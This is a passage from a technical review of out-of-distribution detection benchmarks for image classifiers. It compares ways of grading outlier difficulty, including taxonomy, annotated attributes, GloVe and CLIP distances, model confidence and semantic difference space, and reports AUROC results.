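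The best AUROC was nevertheless higher for the Swedish classifier. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the outlier images sharing a source with the African training images. Image style may have mattered more than how closely the species were related. But the effect depends heavily on the detector, as PostMax lost almost 14 points on the Swedish test.

*DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, searches a labelled collection for the species that look most like a new image. A model that handles both images and text then compares the image with examples of 4 to 16 candidate species and either names one or reports a possible discovery. The system's definition of novelty does not include taxonomic distance.

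A species counts as new if the search finds too little evidence to identify it. In training, an image is labelled a discovery whenever the correct species is missing from the candidates, even if the collection contains it. This provides many difficult examples without extra labelling, since the candidates all look similar to the image. But the same photograph can be a known species with one image encoder and a discovery with another, so the label partly depends on how well the search works.

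### Grading by visible attributes

Instead of inferring appearance from kinship, researchers can describe it directly. For the bird part of SSB, Vaze and colleagues used CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species in which people labelled every image for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They recorded how often each attribute occurs in a species and compared species by the cosine similarity of these lists of frequencies,

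sim(a, b) = (m_a · m_b) / (|m_a| |m_b|),

where m_a holds the frequencies for species a.

Suppose there are only three attributes: yellow breast, hooked bill and red crown. A training species with frequencies (0.9, 0.1, 0) and an outlier with (0.8, 0, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.80, because both usually have a yellow breast. An outlier with (0, 0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.11 to the same training species.

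Vaze and colleagues ranked each outlier species by its highest similarity to any training species, so the bird part uses the minimum rule, unlike the ImageNet part. They trained on 100 species and divided the other 100 into 32 Easy, 34 Medium and 34 Hard. They tried a million ways of choosing the training species and kept the one that made the outliers hardest, so the scores come from a deliberately difficult split.

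They describe the car and aircraft parts as attribute-based too, but the attributes there are parts of the class labels rather than visible features.

| Grade | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | same make as a training class, different model | manufacturer absent from the training set |
| Medium | same make and model, different body type | same manufacturer, different family |
| Hard | same make, model and body type, different year | same family, different variant |

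The aircraft labels form a small taxonomy in which, for example, the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 are variants of one family. Vaze and colleagues say that this taxonomy matches appearance, but they call the car groups the "most troublesome to define" because cars with similar names don't always look similar. A manufacturer can redesign a model completely from one year to the next, or sell almost the same car for several years. The grades also mean different things in the two datasets, since an Easy car shares its make with a training class and an Easy aircraft doesn't.

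The AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 88.3% on Easy to 79.3% on Medium and Hard combined for birds, and from 90.7% to 82.3% for aircraft. For cars, a measure that combines detection with correct classification fell from 92.2% to 81.1%. The AUROC drops for birds and aircraft are larger than the 6-point drop for ImageNet. They are similar to each other, so these results provide no evidence that grading difficulty by attributes works better than grading it by a well-made tree.

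For the bird images, average precision, which here measures how well the lowest scores pick out the outliers, was 67.1% for Easy, 58.2% for Medium and 47.2% for Hard. A random score would get about 25% in each grade, because about a quarter of the images are outliers. Difficulty therefore rises fairly steadily with attribute similarity.

Attributes avoid some of the problems with kinship. A swift and a swallow would get similar descriptions despite their distant relationship, and so would a hoverfly and a wasp if the list included their stripes. But an attribute list covers only the features someone chose to include. CUB's attributes describe only the bird, while a detector receives the whole photograph. Labelling CUB's 312 attributes in every image is also far more work than looking up a species' family.

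Averaging over a species creates another problem when the sexes look different. Suppose a training species has equal numbers of red males and brown females. If red and brown are the only attributes, their frequencies in the species are (0.5, 0.5). An outlier species in which both sexes are brown has frequencies (0, 1), so the similarity is only 0.71, although the outlier looks exactly like the training species' females. Comparing the outlier with males and females separately would give a similarity of 1 with the females, and the outlier would correctly be graded as very hard.

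## Distances learned from data

Labelling attributes by hand takes a lot of work, and a taxonomy covers only the classes its editors included. Models trained on text or images can provide distances for almost any class with much less effort. Researchers have measured distance using embeddings of class names, image features from CLIP, and even the confidence of the classifier under test.

### Similarity between class names

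A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) used 300-number GloVe embeddings to grade the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the inner product of each CIFAR-100 class name's embedding with those of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and kept the largest, which is the minimum rule with a similarity in place of a distance. They then sorted the 100 classes by this value and divided them into ten groups of ten, called the CIFAR100 Splits.

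They also divided a detector score into two parts. Ignoring the constants b_k, the largest logit minus the average logit equals

|h| · (max |w_k| cos φ_k − average |w_k| cos φ_k),

where φ_k is the angle between the image's features h and the weight vector w_k for class k. The first factor is the length of the features, and the second depends only on their direction. Tian and colleagues proposed the length as a score for changes in style and the direction as a score for new classes. The AUROCs below are for an ordinary network.

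| Group | Average similarity | Examples | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 25.0 | pickup truck, squirrel, sea | 75.9% | 86.8% |
| 2 | 22.0 | leopard, rabbit, orchid | 79.6% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 20.2 | lion, bicycle, mountain | 80.4% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 17.8 | wolf, butterfly, road | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 16.3 | tiger, rocket, whale | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| 6 | 14.6 | hamster, mushroom, cup | 81.5% | 91.1% |
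| 7 | 12.7 | fox, house, pear | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 10.2 | streetcar, seal, bottle | 80.0% | 91.9% |
| 9 | 9.0 | orange, table, ray | 79.0% | 93.9% |
| 10 (farthest) | 7.5 | sunflower, clock, telephone | 83.4% | 94.1% |

The farthest group was the easiest to detect and the nearest was the hardest. Direction's AUROC rises by 7.3 points from the first group to the last, but 4.0 of those points come between the first two groups. From the second group to the eighth, the similarity covers two-thirds of its range, but the AUROC rises by only 1.1 points. Here, word similarity identified the easiest and hardest groups but was little use for ranking the classes in between.

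Direction outperformed length in every group, as expected for new classes. It also outperformed length when Tian and colleagues applied strong motion blur to photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes (81.4% against 72.7%). In an ordinary network, then, direction responds to blur as well as to new classes.

Some of the groups are odd. Foxes are farther from the training classes than mountains are, although dogs are a training class, and streetcars are in the eighth group even though CIFAR-10 includes automobiles and trucks. GloVe has one embedding per spelling, so "seal" and "ray" mix the animals with unrelated meanings. Words can also be close because the things they name occur together. This is probably why "sea" is in the nearest group, since ships are a training class. That isn't necessarily a fault, because photographs of ships usually show the sea. Another problem is that the inner product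 grows with the length of an embedding as well as with the match in direction. Cosine similarity would avoid this.

### Splitting image features into meaning and style

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that there is no exact answer to whether an image is OOD. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand one can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, an image labelled "African bush elephant" counts as an outlier in some benchmarks, although "African elephant" is an ID class. They propose measuring how far an image has shifted from the training data instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

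The comparison fits elephants well, but it doesn't fit every example. Another example is an image labelled "athlete" in which the athlete wears a T-shirt, which is an in-distribution (ID) class. The T-shirt clearly belongs to that class, but the label omits it. The user of a detector also still needs a cut-off, even if the scale is continuous.

The IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark measures semantic and covariate shift separately. It multiplies the CLIP embedding of an image or text by a square matrix W, then splits the result into a semantic first half and a covariate second half.

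They learned W from text alone, because it is easy to change the object or the style in a sentence. Each training step uses three texts, such as "a sketch of a dog", "a sketch of a truck" and "a blurry photo of a dog". If d_sem and d_cov are the cosine distances within each half, training minimises

L_sem = d_sem(original, new style) − d_sem(original, new object) + α

L_cov = d_cov(original, new object) − d_cov(original, new style) + α,

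where α is a fixed margin. The semantic half therefore learns to ignore the change to a blurry photo, and the covariate half learns to ignore the truck. A third term keeps W close to orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects the features and loses no information.

As a made-up example of the rotation, suppose CLIP describes each image with two numbers, giving (3, 1) for a photo of a dog, (1, 3) for a photo of a car and (4, 2) for a sketch of a dog. Both numbers change with the style. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the three points into (1.4, 2.8), (−1.4, 2.8) and (1.4, 4.2). Now the first number depends only on the object and the second only on the style.

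CLIP places images and texts in the same feature space, so Long and colleagues applied the same W to photographs. The semantic shift of a test image x is its distance to the closest ID image,

D_sem(x) = min d_sem(x, i) over all ID images i,

and the covariate shift uses the other half in the same way. In practice they took the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. This is again the minimum rule, but for single images, so two photographs of one class can get different distances. They then cut each kind of shift into eight levels and sorted 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into the resulting 8 × 8 grid.

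As a check, they classified ImageNet photographs with each half of the features. The semantic half reached 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% for the full features, and the covariate half reached 7.3%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some information about the class, although they describe its accuracy as extremely low.

Each cell of the grid served as an outlier set for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. To cover styles that are rare in ImageNet, Long and colleagues also used a text-to-image model to generate images in 51 styles, such as pixel art and stained glass. The table shows the fitted change in AUROC, in points, for each one-level increase.

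| Detector (2024) | Semantic, real images | Semantic, synthetic | Covariate, real images | Covariate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | +2.3 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | +2.7 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| KNN | +6.6 | +3.3 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| DICE | +4.5 | +3.0 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| ASH | +5.6 | +3.5 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | +2.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
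| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

On real images, most detectors gained nearly 40 points between the smallest and largest semantic shift, far more than the 6 points between the Easy and Hard sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). But the lowest levels probably contain many images of ID objects, because Long and colleagues did not clean the data by hand, and even an ideal detector would score about 50% on those images. The MSP's AUROC was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the levels with larger semantic shifts. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to labelling problems, but greater distance could explain it just as well.

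GradNorm, which uses gradients computed from the network's output, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features, hardly responded to semantic shift. Long and colleagues suspect that these detectors rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture. This can't fully explain GradNorm's result, because its semantic slope on synthetic images was slightly higher than the MSP's, even though its overall performance on those images fell sharply. GradNorm tends to flag images whose class probabilities are nearly equal, and a generated image usually shows a single object, which makes the probabilities less equal.

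A larger covariate shift made real outliers harder to detect for seven of the eight detectors. Long and colleagues call the effect small, although the MSP's slope adds up to about 14 points over the whole scale. On synthetic images the effect reversed for five detectors. Long and colleagues propose that a moderate change of style disturbs the features a detector uses to detect a new class, whereas an extreme style, such as a paper cut-out, is itself unfamiliar. The numbers fit this explanation, but the two scales differ because the synthetic levels come from the text prompts, not the finished images. Generated images may also contain artifacts that affect the detectors.

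The whole benchmark depends on CLIP to measure distance. Long and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that CLIP was trained on enough data to represent both ID and outlier classes well, though they acknowledge that its text and image features don't match perfectly. Relying on CLIP also makes some comparisons less independent than they look. KNN, the detector with the steepest semantic slope, itself measures the distance to nearby training images, and a CLIP-based detector would use the same features as the benchmark.

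### Ranking classes by a model's own confidence

A more direct approach ignores both words and appearance and asks which outlier classes a given model finds difficult. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, used this approach to build the C-OOD benchmark, in these steps:

1. Remove from ImageNet-21K all ID classes, their ancestors and descendants, duplicates, and classes that usually share an image with an ID class, such as "pool table" with the ID class "pool ball".
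2. For each remaining class, set aside 150 images for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. Average the model's confidence over the 150 images. This is the class's severity.
4. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
5. Take the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and further percentiles up to the 100th, which gives eleven levels from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest).

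The result is almost certain to be a scale of difficulty, because images from classes with high average confidence more often outscore ID images, which tends to lower the AUROC. The test images are separate, so the order can't be due to random variation in the first 150 images. For all 525 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, the AUROC fell as severity rose, and at level 10 it was close to that of random guessing.

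The guarantee is weaker for single classes, because an average can hide differences between a class's images. Suppose every ID image scores 0.8. An outlier class whose images all score 0.7 has an AUROC of 100%. Another class, with half its images scoring 0.9 and half scoring 0.4, averages 0.65 but has an AUROC of 50%. The second class is harder to detect despite its lower severity. Across a thousand classes, such cases should mostly average out.

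The scale is circular as an explanation, because a class is at level 10 when the model was confident about its images, and this confidence also makes the class hard to detect. The level does not distinguish between a close relative in the training set, a familiar background and an ID object in the picture as the cause. Contamination, which affects C-OOD too, is a serious possibility, because images with ID objects should collect at the hardest levels. The confusion log probability, which Winkens and colleagues introduced in 2020, also grades outliers by how readily classifiers confuse them with ID classes. Tian and colleagues object that it reduces difficulty to one dimension without showing what makes the outliers different.

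Each model also gets its own test. Galil and colleagues wanted this because a fixed set of hard classes can be unfair. ImageNet-O, for example, contains images chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and all the other models they tested did better on it than the ResNet-50. But if two models have different level-5 classes, the one with the higher AUROC may simply have had easier classes.

Two models can still be compared at level 10. Suppose model A scores 60% on its own hardest classes and model B scores 52% on its own. A can't do worse on B's hardest classes than on its own, so it scores at least 60% there, compared with B's 52%. A isn't necessarily better on its own hardest classes, where B could score anything from 52% up. By the reverse argument, the model with the higher score at level 0 must also be better on its own easiest classes. The argument doesn't work for the nine levels in between, and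 it assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence are those with the lowest AUROC, which the example above shows is only roughly true.

The level of a class varied a lot between models. For most outlier classes, every level from 0 to 10 occurred with at least one of the 525 models. Galil and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty is usually subjective. It is weaker evidence than it seems, since ten unusual models could account for ten of the levels even if the other 515 agreed. Some classes, such as the viceroy butterfly, were at level 10 for nearly all models. The viceroy closely resembles the monarch, an ID class, and every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

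The ranking of models also depends on severity. The rank correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38. Between many neighbouring levels it is 0.96 or higher, so Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model. The best version of CLIP had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP does poorly on the hardest classes because their names resemble ID names, as "viceroy butterfly" resembles "monarch butterfly".

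In their matched comparisons, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which contains the outlier classes, improved detection over the same network without that pretraining. It helped more than knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, at levels 0 to 3, but distillation helped more at most of the higher levels, which contain the outliers that a model found hardest.

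### How the training labels limit detection

Embeddings and CLIP features give two classes the same distance regardless of what the classifier learned. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, argue that detection depends instead on the differences the training labels required the network to notice. In the simplest case, each ID class is a cloud of points around a centre μ_k, and the semantic difference space is

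S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{K−1} − μ_K),

the set of all directions that can be built from differences between class centres. With K classes it has at most K − 1 dimensions. The directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. They prove, under some assumptions about training, that a linear classifier ends up ignoring the covariate space. A new class whose centre differs from an ID class only there is impossible to tell from that class by the classifier's output, however large the difference.

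Suppose the only features are number of wheels and image brightness, and the ID centres are (0, 5) for dogs and (4, 5) for cars. Their difference is (4, 0), so S contains only the wheels direction. A motorcycle at (2, 5) differs from both classes along S. A polar bear at (0, 9) has the same number of wheels as a dog, so the classifier gives both the same output even though the bear's image is much brighter.

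The clearest experiment used ImageNet's dogs. Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to distinguish 100 breeds, and another on the same breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested both on 26 unfamiliar breeds, with the 100 familiar breeds as ID images. The MSP's AUROC was 74.0% with separate breed labels and 51.4% with the merged label. The WordNet distance between the familiar and unfamiliar breeds was the same in both cases, so a taxonomic ranking of the breeds can't predict this difference unless it takes the training labels into account. (Chance performance is arguably correct for the merged label, because an unfamiliar breed is still a dog.)

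The theory is harder to test on deep networks, where the definition of S relies on an ideal labelling function that nobody can write down and the proof assumes independent inputs. When a network trained only on objects also detected an unfamiliar style, Long and colleagues concluded that the style must differ within the network's semantic difference space. If anything a detector picks up counts as part of S, the theory can't be falsified, so it makes a testable prediction only when a researcher can identify S in advance, as with the dog breeds.

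Long and colleagues also propose a practical check on benchmarks. To estimate how much usable information the network's features contain, they train a linear classifier, or probe, on those features to separate ID images from half of an outlier set. On SSB-hard, the probe reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten detectors reached 77.2%. They see this gap as room for better detectors.

That reading is probably too optimistic. Because of contamination, a detector that responds purely to ID objects could reach only about 79% on SSB's Hard set. The probe did far better, so it must have learned something other than whether an ID object is present. It trained on examples of the outlier images and may have learned to recognise their classes, which a detector with only ID data can't do.

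### Why two benchmarks disagree about style

The results for IS-OOD seem to contradict those for ImageNet-OOD. On IS-OOD, semantic shift had by far the larger effect on most detectors. On ImageNet-OOD, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that several newer detectors flagged familiar classes in new styles more readily than new classes. The two experiments used different images and measured distance differently.

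| | IS-OOD, real images | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Range of styles | mostly ordinary photographs | photographs compared with paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions |
| Range of meanings | from nearly identical to an ID class to very remote | sister classes of ID classes |
| Distance | separate semantic and covariate distances from CLIP | one distance that combines both, from a network trained without labels |
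| Comparison | AUROC at each level of each shift | new classes against new styles at similar distances |

IS-OOD covers a wide range of meanings but a narrow range of styles. About 72% of its real images are in the three lowest covariate levels, and 1.3% are in the two highest. The larger effect of meaning is therefore unsurprising. When the synthetic images added more extreme styles, the semantic slopes shrank, and for the Mahalanobis distance the covariate slope became slightly steeper than the semantic one.

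One step on IS-OOD's semantic scale doesn't represent the same amount of change as one step on its covariate scale, so the slopes can't show which kind of shift a detector is more sensitive to in general. Backgrounds also count as semantic, because ImageNet-21K has labels such as "beach" and "snow". Only style, lighting and image processing count as covariate, so the semantic effect includes some of what other researchers would call covariate shift. ImageNet-OOD avoids comparing steps on different scales by comparing images at similar distances on a single scale, but that distance depends on how its network weighs style against meaning.

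The experiments also tested different effects of style. IS-OOD shows whether an unusual style makes a new class easier or harder to detect, while the comparison with ImageNet-R shows whether detectors flag a familiar class because of its style. A detector could respond strongly to remote classes and still rate a tattoo of a dog as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown tool.

An experiment by Long and colleagues shows the role of style. They used DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in six styles. One of these, Quickdraw, consists of rough line drawings. The researchers trained networks to recognise 300 objects in five of the styles, then tested detectors on 50 new objects in those five styles and on the original 300 objects in the sixth.

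| Style left out | MSP, new objects | MSP, new style | Energy, new objects | Energy, new style | KNN, new objects | KNN, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 75.1% | 80.4% | 74.2% | 86.4% | 65.2% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 76.3% | 76.2% | 75.7% | 79.5% | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| Clip art | 73.1% | 53.0% | 71.9% | 56.5% | 64.5% | 73.7% |

Whether MSP and Energy are more sensitive to a new style or to new objects depends on the style. They flagged Quickdraw line drawings more readily than new objects but rarely flagged clip art, so testing only one of these styles would give a misleading picture of whether style or meaning matters more. The result also depends on the detector, since KNN flagged the new style more readily than new objects in all three tests.

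The MSP and Energy flagged line drawings most, and the networks also classified them least accurately. The networks labelled 14.5% of the line drawings correctly, compared with 21.9% of the infographics and 61.7% of the clip art. For failure detection, flagging a line drawing would therefore usually be correct.
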